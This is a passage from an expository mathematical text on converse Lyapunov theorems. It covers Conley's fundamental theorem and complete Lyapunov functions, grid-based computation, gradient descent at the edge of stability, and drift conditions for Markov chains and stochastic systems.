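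Kellett and Teel (2002), in *On robustness of stability and Lyapunov functions for discontinuous difference equations*, show what goes wrong in such cases. They prove that for an upper semicontinuous difference inclusion, strong asymptotic stability of the origin from every starting state is equivalent to the existence of a smooth V. This theorem does not apply directly to a discontinuous equation, but it can apply after regularization, which roughly means adding to each next state the limits of the next states from nearby points. In the example, regularization gives a state (0, y) two possible successors, (0, y/2) and (0, 2|y|). A solution that always takes the second goes to infinity, so the regularized system is not strongly stable.

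The example is artificial, but the problem also occurs in engineering. A model predictive controller repeatedly computes the best plan over a limited horizon, carries out the first move and plans again. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) gives cases in which the controlled system is asymptotically stable but has no robustness. In these cases, the plan must either satisfy constraints on the state or end in a prescribed place after a short horizon. The Lyapunov function for such controllers is typically the objective value of the best plan from each state. Under these constraints it can jump, because a slight change in the state can rule out the plan that was best.

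### Systems that may choose their motion

For weak stability, V only has to decrease along one of the available velocities. Despite this weaker requirement, a smooth V may not exist, even when the system is continuous.

Kellett's example is a point in the plane that can move in any direction at speed up to 1, with the unit circle as its target. The point can head straight for the circle from anywhere, so the circle is weakly asymptotically stable. Suppose V is continuously differentiable, 0 on the circle and positive elsewhere. Then V has a maximum on the closed disc bounded by the circle. Since V is 0 on the circle, this maximum is at an interior point, where the gradient is zero. At that point ∇V · w = 0 for every velocity w, so no direction makes V fall at the required rate.

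Distance from the circle does decrease. Inside the disc it is 1 − |x|, whose graph is a cone with its tip above the centre, so moving away from the centre in any direction lowers it at rate 1. Averaging would round off the tip and create the flat point that the argument rules out. The argument excludes only smooth functions, and Kellett cites a general theorem that gives a locally Lipschitz V for weakly stable closed sets under mild conditions.

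The kink arises because all directions from the centre are equally good, and the point must move in one of them. If a continuous rule assigning a velocity to each state made the circle an attractor for the whole plane, the resulting equation would have a smooth Lyapunov function, because the circle is compact. The same argument excludes such a function, so any rule that works must jump somewhere. Near the jump, a tiny error in measuring the position can reverse the direction of motion, and repeated errors can keep the point hovering there.

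Clarke and colleagues found that when the target is a single point, a system can have a continuously differentiable V only if the velocities available at states near the target, taken together, include every sufficiently small vector. A tricycle that has to reach a given position and heading does not meet this condition, because near the required heading it can roll forwards or backwards but cannot slide directly sideways. From some starting positions, its rider has to make a discontinuous choice between turning the handlebars left and right. The condition is not enough for targets in general. Kellett's circle meets it, since every small velocity is available at every state, but has no continuously differentiable V.

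Weakly stable systems that move in steps have a smooth V if, away from the target, the set of possible next states varies continuously with the current state. Suppose the point in the plane chooses a displacement of length up to 0.5 at each step, and let V = (1 − |x|²)². This V is smooth, with a flat maximum of 1 at the centre, and one step of length 0.5 from there in any direction lowers it to 0.5625. The flatness no longer prevents a decrease because the point keeps its direction for the whole step. The same remedy works for the tricycle if the rider chooses left or right and keeps to that choice for a set time, long enough that a small measurement error can no longer reverse it.

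## What does Conley's theorem say about systems with cycles, chaos or several attractors?

Each converse theorem so far deals with one attractor and its basin. Many systems have several attractors, some of them cycles or chaotic sets, and some systems have no attractor smaller than the whole space. In 1978 Charles Conley published a theorem that covers all of these cases. Every flow on a compact space has a continuous function that strictly decreases along trajectories, except at states to which the system can return with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) proposed its title as the theorem's name because the theorem answers in one sentence the basic question of the subject, what happens to each state in the long run.

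### The theorem for a finite graph

Suppose a machine has five states. From A it can go to B or E, from B to C, and from C back to B or on to D. D and E lead only to themselves. Grouping the states that can reach each other puts B and C together and leaves every other state on its own. If D gets the number 1, E gets 2, the pair B and C gets 3, and A gets 4, then every move between groups leads to a lower number.

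Such a numbering exists for every finite graph. If arrows led from one group to another and back, the two would be a single group, so the groups form no loops. Some group therefore has no arrow leaving it. That group gets the lowest number and is removed, and the same step is repeated with the groups that are left.

B and C must have the same number, because each leads to the other and the number never rises along an arrow. D and E could swap numbers, because neither leads to the other.

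The relation "can reach" is too strict for a flow, because trajectories typically approach an equilibrium without arriving. A system that passes close to one equilibrium on its way to the next therefore has no exact path through the first. Conley loosened the relation by allowing small jumps.

### Chains

Given a jump size ε > 0 and a time T > 0, a chain from x to y starts at x, follows the flow for a time of at least T, jumps by less than ε, and repeats these two steps until a jump lands on y. In symbols, it is a sequence x = x₁, x₂, …, xₙ₊₁ = y with times tᵢ ≥ T such that the distance from φ(tᵢ, xᵢ) to xᵢ₊₁ is less than ε for every i. Without the minimum time, a rapid series of tiny jumps could carry the state against the flow.

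A state x is chain recurrent if, for every ε and T, there is a chain from x back to x. Two chain recurrent states belong to the same chain component if, for every ε and T, there are chains from each to the other. The chain components correspond to the groups in the graph, and the states that are not chain recurrent correspond to states like A, which lie on no loop.

For the spiral sink, only the origin is chain recurrent. A state at distance r from the origin flows to within re^(−T) of it before the first jump. If ε is less than r(1 − e^(−T)), the jump leaves the state closer than r. The same happens at every later step, so the chain never returns to distance r.

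Conley, as quoted by Norton, chose this definition because he wanted to study rough equations in rough terms. Equations describe planets very accurately, but for something like an animal population we may have only a rough relation between the variables and their rates of change. A trajectory looks like a chain to an observer who knows positions only to within ε.

A complete Lyapunov function is a continuous function V with the following properties:

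- V strictly decreases along every trajectory outside the chain recurrent set.
- V is constant on each chain component and takes different values on different components.
- The values of V on the chain recurrent set form a compact set that contains no interval.

Conley's theorem is that every continuous flow on a compact metric space has one.

### Attractors and repellers

Conley built V from attractors. Each attractor A has a repeller A*, the set of all states outside the basin of A, where trajectories do not converge to A. This repeller would be an attractor if time ran backwards. The trajectory through any state outside both sets approaches A forward in time and A* backward in time.

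Consider x' = x − x³ on the interval from −1 to 1. It has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1, and every other state moves away from 0 towards the nearer end. The attractor {1} has the repeller [−1, 0], and the attractor {−1} has the repeller [0, 1]. The sets {1} ∪ [−1, 0] and {−1} ∪ [0, 1] intersect only at −1, 0 and 1, which are exactly the chain recurrent states.

In general, the chain recurrent set is the intersection of the sets A ∪ A* over all attractors A. The proof uses trapping regions, which are open sets U that the flow carries inside themselves by some time T and keeps there, with a gap between the moved set and the edge of U. Every attractor has arbitrarily small trapping regions around it, and every trapping region U contains an attractor, which is what remains of U in the limit as time goes to infinity.

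Suppose first that x is outside A ∪ A* for some attractor A. Then x is in the basin of A but not in A, so some trapping region U around A excludes x. For large enough T, the flow carries both x and all of U into the interior of U. If ε is smaller than the distance from there to the boundary of U, any chain from x is inside U after its first jump and stays there. It cannot return to x, so x is not chain recurrent.

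Conversely, suppose that x is not chain recurrent, so that for some ε and T no chain leads from x back to x. Let U be the set of states that chains with this ε and T can reach from x. The flow carries U and its boundary back into U, because a chain that reaches a state can be extended by following the flow for another T and making one more small jump. So U is a trapping region and contains an attractor A. The trajectory from x enters U, so x is in the basin of A, but x is not in U and therefore not in A. Hence x is outside A ∪ A*.

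### From pairs to one function

Each pair has a function h that is 0 on A, 1 on A*, and strictly decreasing along every trajectory in between. Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman (2026), in *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions*, give Conley's construction, which starts from relative distance:

ℓ(x) = d(x, A) / (d(x, A) + d(x, A*)).

This has the right values on A and A*, but it can rise for a while, just as the distance from an attractor can. Conley replaced it with the largest value still to come,

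k(x) = sup over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(φ(t, x)),

which never rises, since moving forward only removes values from the supremum. (Yoshizawa's function works in the same way.) Near a state between A* and A the supremum only involves a finite stretch of time, because ℓ is small after that, and so k is continuous. But k can stay flat until the largest value has passed. An average over the future removes the flat stretches:

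h(x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) k(φ(s, x)) ds.

If h took the same value at x and at φ(t, x), then k would be periodic along the trajectory from x, with period t. That is impossible, because k is positive at x and tends to 0 along the trajectory.

There are only countably many attractor-repeller pairs. Franks (2017) proves this in *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunov Functions*, using the fact that a compact metric space has a countable collection of open sets whose unions give every open set. For each attractor A, finitely many sets from this collection cover A and lie inside a trapping region, and these sets determine A. A countable collection has only countably many finite subcollections.

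So the pairs form a list, with functions h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. The complete Lyapunov function is

V(x) = Σ 2hₙ(x)/3ⁿ.

The sum converges uniformly, so it is continuous. If x is not chain recurrent, it lies outside both the attractor and the repeller of some pair, so at least one term strictly decreases along its orbit and no term increases. If x is chain recurrent, every hₙ(x) is 0 or 1, so V(x) can be written in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 2. V(x) therefore lies in the Cantor set, which contains no interval.

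The weights also ensure that V takes different values on different components. Two numbers that use only the digits 0 and 2 in base 3 are equal only if all their digits agree. (Weights of 1/2ⁿ would not work, since 1/2 equals 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ….) So V(x) = V(y) for chain recurrent x and y only if they belong to the same attractors. If x and y are in different components, say with no chain from x to y for some ε and T, then the states that chains with this ε and T can reach from x form a trapping region whose attractor contains x but not y.

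For x' = x − x³ two pairs are enough. With h₁ for the attractor {1} and h₂ for {−1}, V = 2h₁/3 + 2h₂/9 is 8/9 at the unstable equilibrium 0, 2/3 at −1 and 2/9 at 1. Listing the pairs in the opposite order swaps the values at −1 and 1. As Norton points out, different complete Lyapunov functions generally put the components in different orders, all of which respect the direction of the flow. If V is the objective of this system, its ranking of the two attractors is arbitrary.

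A system can have infinitely many components, so it is often more convenient to group them into finitely many sets. A Morse decomposition is a numbered list of disjoint compact invariant sets M₁, …, Mₘ such that every other trajectory comes from a set with a higher number and goes to one with a lower number. *Notes on Complete Lyapunov Functions* (Lam, 2021) shows that there is then a continuous function V that equals i on Mᵢ and strictly decreases along all other trajectories. V numbers the sets as in the finite graph and varies continuously between them.

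### Cycles and chaos

Consider a system in the plane with a limit cycle, in polar coordinates:

r' = r(1 − r²), θ' = 1.

The origin is an unstable equilibrium, and every other trajectory spirals towards the circle r = 1 and goes round it forever. Let V = (1 − r²)². Then

V' = 2(1 − r²)(−2r) · r(1 − r²) = −4r²(1 − r²)².

V decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the origin, where it is 1, and on the circle, where it is 0. On any disc of radius larger than 1, the origin and the circle are the two chain components, and V is a complete Lyapunov function.

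The angle does not appear in V and, as with the spiral sink, the speed and direction of rotation do not affect V'. Any other function that never rises along trajectories must also be constant on the circle, because the motion there is periodic. For a pendulum clock, such a function falls as the swing settles to its proper width and is constant during the settled swing, when the clock serves its purpose of keeping time.

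V is constant on a chaotic set, as it is on a cycle. The doubling map, for example, sends a point x on a circle of circumference 1 to 2x, so a small difference between two starting points doubles at each step. Bernardi and colleagues note that its periodic points are dense, meaning that every arc contains some. A continuous function that never rises along trajectories must be constant along each periodic one and therefore, because the periodic points are dense, along every trajectory. Some trajectories also come arbitrarily close to every point of the circle, so V is the same everywhere. When a chaotic set is an attractor in a larger space, V falls as the state approaches the set and is constant on it, although the state keeps moving erratically. Lewis (2025) remarks in *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* that chain recurrent motion can be extremely complicated and that the theorem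 only separates it from the rest.

### Convergence without an objective

On a circle, consider the flow

θ' = 1 − cos θ.

This is the motion on the one-way circle of Dahleh and colleagues, at twice the speed. Every trajectory converges to θ = 0 in the direction of increasing θ, but this equilibrium is not stable.

Every point of this circle is chain recurrent. From any starting point, a chain can follow the flow until just short of 0, jump across 0, and follow the flow round the circle back to the start. The flow after the jump can be slow, but there is no upper limit on how long a chain can take. Since cot(θ/2) decreases at the constant rate 1, a state at θ = 0.01 needs about 200 units of time to reach the far side.

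The whole circle is thus one component, and a complete Lyapunov function is constant. The earlier argument against a Lyapunov function for this motion also shows that any continuous function that never rises along the motion is constant. Such a function cannot rise as θ increases from just above 0 to just below 2π, but it approaches the same value at both ends because they are next to the same point. Bernardi and colleagues state this more generally, for flows on the circle that move in one direction and stop at only countably many points.

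No continuous function of this system's state decreases along every path to 0. Even so, an observer who saw the system settle at 0 from each of a thousand starting points might well say that 0 is its goal.

The convergence is also fragile. In θ' = 1.001 − cos θ, the speed never reaches zero, so the state goes round forever, about once every 140 units of time. Chains in the original system already show this fragility, because their definition allows small jumps.

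### Systems that never lose volume

A frictionless pendulum preserves area in the plane of angle and angular velocity. A patch of starting states changes shape over time, but its area stays the same. More generally, the equations of mechanics without friction preserve volume in this sense.

If a map preserves a finite volume on a connected compact space, and every open set has positive volume, then Conley's function V is constant and does not distinguish any point from any other. This follows from Franks's proof that chains lead from every point to every other in such a system. The forward images of a small open set U all have the same volume. Because the total volume is finite, two of these images must overlap, and then some image overlaps U itself. Hence every point is chain recurrent. Each chain component is open, and a connected space cannot be split into several disjoint open pieces,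 so there is only one component. V is constant on each component, so it is constant on the whole space.

Volume preservation also rules out attractors smaller than the whole space, because the flow would have to carry a trapping region into its own interior and leave a gap, which would reduce the region's volume.

The energy of a frictionless pendulum differs between trajectories, but a complete Lyapunov function for it is constant because small jumps can change the energy a little at a time. A child on a swing gets from rest to a high arc in the same way, by adding a little energy at a time.

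### States that can return only in theory

A function that never increases along any trajectory can still decrease at chain recurrent states. Bernardi and colleagues describe a flow on a circle in which one arc consists of equilibria and all other points move in one direction, from one end of the arc to the other. A chain can cross the arc in many small jumps, so every point is chain recurrent and any complete Lyapunov function is constant. But another continuous function decreases along the moving part of the circle and increases only along the arc, where the points are fixed, so it never increases along a trajectory.

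*Efficient Computation of Lyapunov Functions for Morse Decompositions*, by Goullet, Harker and colleagues, states that the chain recurrent set is the smallest set outside which a continuous function can strictly decrease. The example shows that this is not always true, since a continuous function can sometimes strictly decrease outside a smaller set.

An epidemic model has the same structure. Let S be the share of people who can catch a disease and I the share who are infected, and suppose nobody is born or loses immunity. Then S + I falls at a rate proportional to I, so it decreases strictly as long as anyone is infected. Every disease-free state is an equilibrium, and an outbreak leads from one with many susceptible people to one with few. Small jumps along the disease-free states can raise S again, so the outbreak is chain recurrent. Bernardi and colleagues then add births and fading immunity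 at a very slow rate. For suitable parameters, the model has a stable limit cycle in which outbreaks recur, because this slow drift, instead of small jumps, now returns the state to where an outbreak can start.

In 1978 Robert Easton proposed a stricter definition, strong chain recurrence, which requires the sum of all the jumps in a chain to be small, so many small jumps can't add up to a large one. Fathi and Pageault proved in 2015 that every homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse) has a Lipschitz function that strictly decreases outside the strong chain recurrent set. Bernardi, Florio and Wiseman later proved versions for flows.

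Strong chain recurrence has two drawbacks. It depends on how one measures distance, whereas chain recurrence on a compact space does not, and the strong chain recurrent set can change abruptly. If an arbitrarily small change to the equations makes the points of the resting arc move slowly forward, the set grows from the arc to the whole circle. Bernardi and colleagues note that the chain recurrent set never grows suddenly like this. Some of the additional functions that strong chain recurrence allows therefore exist only for exactly the given equations.

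### Extensions, and errors in the proofs

Conley worked with continuous-time flows on compact spaces. Franks gives the proof for homeomorphisms, using sums instead of integrals. In the 1990s, Mike Hurley extended the theory to noncompact spaces and to semiflows, which run forwards in time but not necessarily backwards.

Without compactness, the definition of a chain needs to change, because which points are chain recurrent can depend on the choice of distance. Lewis repeats an example in which every point of the upper half-plane moves to the right at speed 1. With ordinary distance, no point is chain recurrent, because small jumps cannot make up for the motion. With hyperbolic distance, which makes a horizontal step shorter the higher up it is, every point is chain recurrent, because a chain can climb, travel left in short jumps, and come down again. Yet the same functions are continuous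 and the same sets are attractors under both distances. Hurley addressed this by letting the permitted jump ε(x) be any positive continuous function of the state, so the jumps may have to shrink far away.

In 1998 Hurley proved that every continuous map on a separable metric space (one with a countable dense subset, like the rational points on a line) has a complete Lyapunov function. Patrão (2011), in *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions for semiflows on separable metric spaces*, extended the result to continuous time, but according to Lewis that proof has errors. It relies on chain components being connected, which as far as Lewis knows has been proved only for compact spaces. It also assumes that the complement of an invariant set is invariant, which is true for flows but not for semiflows. For example, if a tank drains in finite time, the empty state is invariant, but the set of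 non-empty states is not, because they all eventually lead to the empty one. Hurley's 1995 paper on the continuous case also had a few mistakes, and Lewis reports that a 2002 paper corrected them but introduced others.

Lewis's repaired proof keeps Patrão's main idea. Look at the system only once per unit of time, and let ℓ be a complete Lyapunov function for the resulting map, which has the same chain components as the flow. Between these moments ℓ may go up and down, so Lewis averages it over one unit of time:

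L(x) = ∫₀¹ ℓ(φ(s, x)) ds.

Moving forward by t changes L by the integral of ℓ(φ(s + 1, x)) − ℓ(φ(s, x)) over s from 0 to t. Each difference compares two states one time unit apart, so none is positive, and L strictly decreases outside the chain recurrent set. The result covers every continuous-time flow or semiflow on a separable metric space. The theorem therefore holds despite the mistakes, and Conley's compact case was never in doubt.

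Hafstein and Suhr proved in 2021 that V can be smooth for smooth differential equations. *Existence of complete Lyapunov functions with prescribed orbital derivative* (2021) uses a stricter definition than Conley's, requiring V to have a continuous gradient that is zero at every chain recurrent state. It studies how freely one can choose V's rate of decrease elsewhere. Kvalheim, Gustafson and Koditschek (2021) extended the theory to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bouncing ball.

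### Computing the decomposition on a grid

A computer can carry out a version of Conley's proof using finite graphs. Kalies, Mischaikow and VanderVorst turned the proof into an algorithm in 2005, and Ban and Kalies made it practical in *A Computational Approach to Conley's Decomposition Theorem*. Their method divides the space into small boxes and draws an arrow from box G to box H if the map sends some point of G into H. The program may draw extra arrows to allow for rounding errors, but it must not miss any, so that every true trajectory follows a path in the graph.

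Standard algorithms take time proportional to the size of the graph to find the groups of boxes that can reach each other. Together, the groups that contain a loop cover the chain recurrent set. On a finite grid, exact return is indistinguishable from return with jumps about the size of a box, so chain recurrence is the natural notion of return for computation. For θ' = 1 − cos θ, every grid, however fine, gives a graph with a loop all the way around the circle.

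One of Ban and Kalies's examples is small enough to work through by hand. The map f(x) = 2.5x(1 − x) acts on the interval from 0 to 5/8, which they cut into five equal pieces, G₁ to G₅. The map sends points in G₁ to G₁, G₂ or G₃, points in G₂ to G₃ or G₄, points in G₃ to G₄ or G₅, and points in G₄ and G₅ to G₅. The only loops are at G₁, which contains the unstable fixed point 0, and at G₅, which contains the stable fixed point 0.6. So G₅ is an attractor and G₁ is its repeller.

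Numbering the boxes from top to bottom would give a function that falls along the arrows, but Goullet and colleagues warn that these functions generally do not converge to a continuous Lyapunov function as the boxes shrink. Ban and Kalies use distances, as Conley did. For each box between repeller and attractor, they take the largest relative distance ℓ at that box or any box it can reach, and average this with the function's highest value among the boxes its arrows lead to. If ℓ is measured from the midpoints of the boxes, the function takes the values 1, 0.56, 0.29, 0.08 and 0 on G₁ to G₅. Ban and Kalies prove that, for suitably chosen attractor-repeller pairs on increasingly fine grids, these step functions converge uniformly to a continuous Lyapunov function.

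With several attractors, the program combines the functions for all the pairs in a weighted sum. There can be up to 2ˢ pairs for s components, though there are often far fewer. Goullet and colleagues show that it is enough to use the attractors that are not unions of smaller ones. They also compress the grid, so that it takes about 1/416 of the memory of a straightforward one.

Ban and Kalies also ran the method on the logistic map λx(1 − x). At λ = 3.3, where a cycle of two points attracts almost every starting point, a grid of 131,072 intervals gave three components. At λ = 3.835, where the map has a stable cycle of three points and a chaotic repeller, a grid of 1,048,576 intervals gave four components. For the van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit model with a limit cycle, a grid of 16,384 boxes in the plane gave two components, the unstable equilibrium in the middle and the cycle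 around it. The computed function is lowest along the whole cycle and highest at the equilibrium, much like (1 − r²)² inside the circle.

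## What changes when time runs in steps and the motion is noisy?

A function V that decreases along a flow may increase when a computer follows the same flow in steps, because a long step can overshoot. Random noise can also increase V for a moment, so for most noisy systems we can only require that V decrease on average. Converse theorems exist in both settings, but under noise they must assume more than convergence.

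### From an integral to a sum

For a system whose next state is x⁺ = f(x), a Lyapunov function must satisfy V(f(x)) < V(x) outside the attractor. Massera's integral becomes a sum over the present state x₀ = x and the later states x₁, x₂ and so on:

V(x) = α(|x₀|) + α(|x₁|) + α(|x₂|) + ….

One step removes the first term, so V falls by exactly α(|x|). For a linear system x⁺ = Ax, the Lyapunov equation becomes AᵀPA − P = −Q. Kellett credits Stein with proving that this equation has a positive definite solution P for every positive definite Q exactly when the origin is asymptotically stable. Gordon proved the first converse theorems for nonlinear discrete-time equations.

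The spiral sink shows what a step can do. Suppose a program simulates it by repeatedly adding h times the velocity to the state. Each step then multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

(1 − h)² + 4h² = 1 − 2h + 5h²,

which is below 1 only if h < 0.4. With h = 0.5 the squared distance grows by a quarter at every step, although it shrinks along the flow. The circling part of the velocity does not affect V', but a finite step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. Faster circling makes this worse. If 200s replace the 2s in the equations, h has to be below about 0.00005.

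### Gradient descent on a parabola

Gradient descent tries to minimize a function, usually called the loss, by repeatedly stepping against its gradient. The step size η multiplies the gradient. On the loss Lx²/2, where L is the curvature, the rule is

x⁺ = x − ηLx = (1 − ηL)x.

The update x → (1 − ηL)x converges to 0 from every starting point exactly when |1 − ηL| < 1, that is, when 0 < η < 2/L. Each step multiplies the loss by (1 − ηL)², so the loss is a Lyapunov function within this range. When L = 4, η must be below 0.5. With η = 0.45, x changes sign at every step and its size shrinks by a fifth. With η = 0.5, x alternates forever between its starting value and the negative of that value. With η = 0.6, its size grows by 40 per cent per step.

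Other losses obey a similar rule, the descent lemma. If the gradient changes at most L times as fast as the state, one step of size η lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηL/2) times the squared length of the gradient. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) starts from this lemma, as does much of optimization theory. Wilson writes in the abstract of her thesis, *Lyapunov Arguments in Optimization*, that essentially all convergence proofs in the field present a Lyapunov function and show that it decreases.

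### Training at the edge of stability

Successful training of a neural network often leaves the region where the descent lemma applies. The relevant curvature is the sharpness S, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, and the limit on the step size becomes S < 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) describe a typical run in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. They trained an image classifier with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness rose until it reached 200 around step 2,900. The weights then began to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction, more widely each time, and the loss went up. But the sharpness soon dropped below 200, the bouncing died down, and the cycle began again. The loss rose and fell over short stretches but decreased over long ones. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

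The sharpness drops because of the bouncing. Suppose the weights are at w + au, where w is the centre of the bouncing, u is the sharpest direction and a is the displacement. To second order in a, the gradient there is

∇ℓ(w) + aSu + ½a²∇S(w),

where ℓ is the loss. Since a keeps changing sign, the middle term averages out. The last term does not, because a² is never negative, and so the bouncing pushes the weights towards lower sharpness.

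Cohen and colleagues average over the bouncing to get a differential equation for the centre, which they call the central flow:

w' = −η(∇ℓ + ½σ²∇S).

Here σ² is the average of a². It is 0 below the threshold. At the threshold, if the loss gradient alone would raise the sharpness S further, σ² takes the one value that holds S at 2/η. The flow then follows the negative gradient of the loss with its component along ∇S removed. If p is what remains of the gradient, the loss at the centre changes at the rate −η|p|². So the loss falls unless p = 0, provided it is evaluated at the smoothed weights instead of the actual ones.

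This is weaker than a Lyapunov function for gradient descent itself. The centre is an average over many steps, so its loss is not a function of the current weights. The loss at the actual weights is higher by about σ²/η on average, and this gap can grow.

The derivation is also heuristic and covers only training that uses all the data at every step. Experiments on several kinds of network support it. The central flow stays close to the actual path for thousands of steps, though it becomes less accurate when η is very large or the loss spikes. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) found a setting in which the central flow appears as a limit. The loss there is a steep valley plus a gentle slope of size ε along its floor. The weights bounce at every step, the sharpness cycles over roughly 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes roughly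 1/ε steps. Berthier regards his results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence and notes that artificial examples can break the prediction.

A different approach uses a function of two consecutive states. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, introduced the "edge coupling"

A(w, w⁺) = ℓ(w) + ℓ(w⁺) − |w − w⁺|²/(2η),

whose critical points are the resting points of gradient descent and the orbits that alternate between two states. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive the central flow from it and extend the result to momentum methods and Adam, a widely used optimizer. They also derive a finer model in which the midpoint of the two states moves down this function while their separation moves up it. The edge coupling therefore organizes the motion without having to decrease.

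Researchers have proved for some simple models that the unstable phase of gradient descent ends. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that this phase lasts at most a number of steps proportional to the step size η, after which the loss falls at every step.

### Drift in Markov chains

A Markov chain moves at random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state. Let PV(x) be the expected value of V one step after the chain is at x. The Foster-Lyapunov drift condition asks for a function V ≥ 0, a finite set F and a number b such that

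- PV(x) ≤ V(x) − 1 for x outside F,
- PV(x) ≤ V(x) − 1 + b for x in F.

So V falls by at least 1 on average outside F and may rise by a limited amount inside it. The statistician F. G. Foster announced a version of the criterion in the discussion of a 1951 paper on queues and published a proof in 1953. In Kuntz's version (*Markov chains revisited*, 2020), suitable V and b exist for a given F if and only if the expected time to return to F is finite from every state.

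The converse half has a short proof, because the expected time to reach F is itself a drift function. Let u(x) be the expected number of steps to reach F from x, with u = 0 in F. Outside F, each step reduces the expected remaining time by one on average, so Pu(x) = u(x) − 1. The function u is Massera's sum averaged over the possible futures, with α equal to 1 outside F and 0 inside.

u is also the smallest solution. Any other solution V satisfies V(x) ≥ 1 + PV(x) outside F. Applying the inequality repeatedly to the PV term adds the probability that the chain is still outside F after one step, then after two steps, and so on. Together with the initial 1, these probabilities add up to u(x), so V(x) ≥ u(x).

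Consider a walk on 0, 1, 2, … that steps up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7, except that at 0 it stays put instead of stepping down. It loses 0.4 per step on average. For V(x) = 2.5x,

PV(x) = 0.3 · 2.5(x + 1) + 0.7 · 2.5(x − 1) = 2.5x − 1,

and so the expected time to reach 0 from x is 2.5x steps. From 10 the walk needs 25 steps on average, and V rises in about three steps out of ten along the way. At 0 itself, PV = 0.75, so b = 1.75 is enough, and 1.75 is also the expected time to return to 0. The function 2.5x + (7/3)ˣ − 1 falls by exactly 1 on average too, but it is far larger than the expected time, which is why the theorem has to pick out the smallest solution.

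Convergence alone does not guarantee a drift function. A walk that steps up or down with probability one half reaches 0 with certainty, but the expected time is infinite because some of its excursions are extremely long. Kuntz shows directly that no V works. The drift condition would require

V(x + 1) − V(x) ≤ V(x) − V(x − 1) − 2

at every x beyond F. The increments of V would then drop by at least 2 at each state, and V would eventually be negative. For this walk V(x) = x stays constant on average, and a weaker criterion, which only forbids V to rise on average outside F, is enough to prove that the walk keeps returning.

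### Supermartingales and stability in probability

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given its history, is at most its present value. A gambler's fortune is one if no bet favours the gambler. If V falls by at least 1 per step on average outside F, then V plus the number of steps is a supermartingale until the chain reaches F. Its expected value never exceeds V(x), so the expected time to reach F is at most V(x). *T. E. Harris's contributions to recurrent Markov processes and stochastic flows* (2011) gives this argument as the idea behind Richard Tweedie's extension of Foster's criterion to chains on general state spaces.

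In continuous time, suppose the state follows x' = f(x) plus random pushes whose covariance over a short time t is 2Dt. The matrix D is the diffusion matrix. The average rate of change of V is then

𝓛V = ∇V · f + Σ Dᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The second term appears because random pushes raise the average of a function that curves upwards. The Russian mathematician Rafail Khasminskii built a stability theory from conditions on 𝓛V. If 𝓛V ≤ −1 outside a bounded set, V bounds the expected time to reach that set, as for Markov chains. With D equal to the identity, the spiral sink has 𝓛V = 4 − 2V for V = x² + y². So V falls on average where it is above 2 and rises where it is below 2, and noise keeps the state from settling at the origin.

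An equilibrium can survive if the noise vanishes there. It is stable in probability if trajectories that start close enough stay near it forever with probability as close to 1 as we like. This holds if V is positive away from the equilibrium and 𝓛V ≤ 0 nearby. A nonnegative supermartingale that starts at v reaches c with probability at most v/c, so a trajectory that starts where V is tiny will probably never reach a surrounding sphere on which V is at least c. If 𝓛V is strictly negative away from the equilibrium, trajectories that stay nearby also converge to it.

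Without noise, any increasing rescaling of V, such as V² or √V, falls whenever V does. Under noise the choice of scale matters. In the equation

dx = x dt + 2x dW,

where dW stands for the random pushes, the state would grow like eᵗ without the noise. For V = x² the formula gives 𝓛V = 6V, so the average of x² grows like e⁶ᵗ. But for V = |x|^(1/4) it gives 𝓛V = −V/8, and almost every trajectory converges to 0. A few rare, enormous excursions account for the growing average. Someone who tested only x² would conclude that the system explodes.

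Converse theorems for stability in probability came late. Teel, Hespanha and Subbaraman proved one for discrete-time systems in *A converse Lyapunov theorem and robustness for asymptotic stability in probability* (2014). These systems can have random inputs and also several possible next states for a given input. Under mild regularity conditions, if the attractor is globally asymptotically stable in probability, there is a continuous function V, smooth outside the attractor, whose expected value decreases along solutions. As in the deterministic theory, the stability also survives small errors whose permitted size depends on the state.

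The corresponding question for stochastic differential equations is still partly open. According to *On robustness, input-to-state stability and backstepping for stochastic differential equations* (2026), a converse theorem from the 1960s does not guarantee a smooth V, and a V that is twice differentiable away from the origin is known to exist only when the convergence is exponential. This gap matters in practice because 𝓛V contains second derivatives of V. Osinenko and Yaremenko (2025), in *Some remarks on stochastic converse Lyapunov theorems*, treat controlled chains that may fail to settle with probability up to η, and construct functions that decay with probability at least 1 − η.

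### Noise can select a function

A system with an attractor has many Lyapunov functions, and so far we have had no way to choose among them. Steady noise singles one out because it spreads the state over a stationary distribution. The negative logarithm of that distribution's density is a function of the state that is low where the system spends most of its time.

For a linear system x' = Ax with a constant diffusion matrix D, the stationary distribution is a Gaussian whose covariance matrix C satisfies

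AC + CAᵀ = −2D.

This is a Lyapunov equation with Aᵀ in place of A and 2D in place of Q. The negative logarithm of the density is ½xᵀC⁻¹x, up to a constant. For the spiral sink with D equal to the identity, C is also the identity, and the function is (x² + y²)/2.

Now let the noise be six times as strong in the x direction, so that D = diag(6, 1). The equation gives C the diagonal entries 4 and 3 and the off-diagonal entry 1, and the function becomes

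Φ = (3x² − 2xy + 4y²)/22.

Φ is also a Lyapunov function of the spiral sink without noise, since

Φ' = −(5x² − 4xy + 2y²)/11,

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But it ranks states differently. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the origin, yet Φ is 5/22 at one and 9/22 at the other. The forces in the system are the same in both cases, and only the noise has changed.

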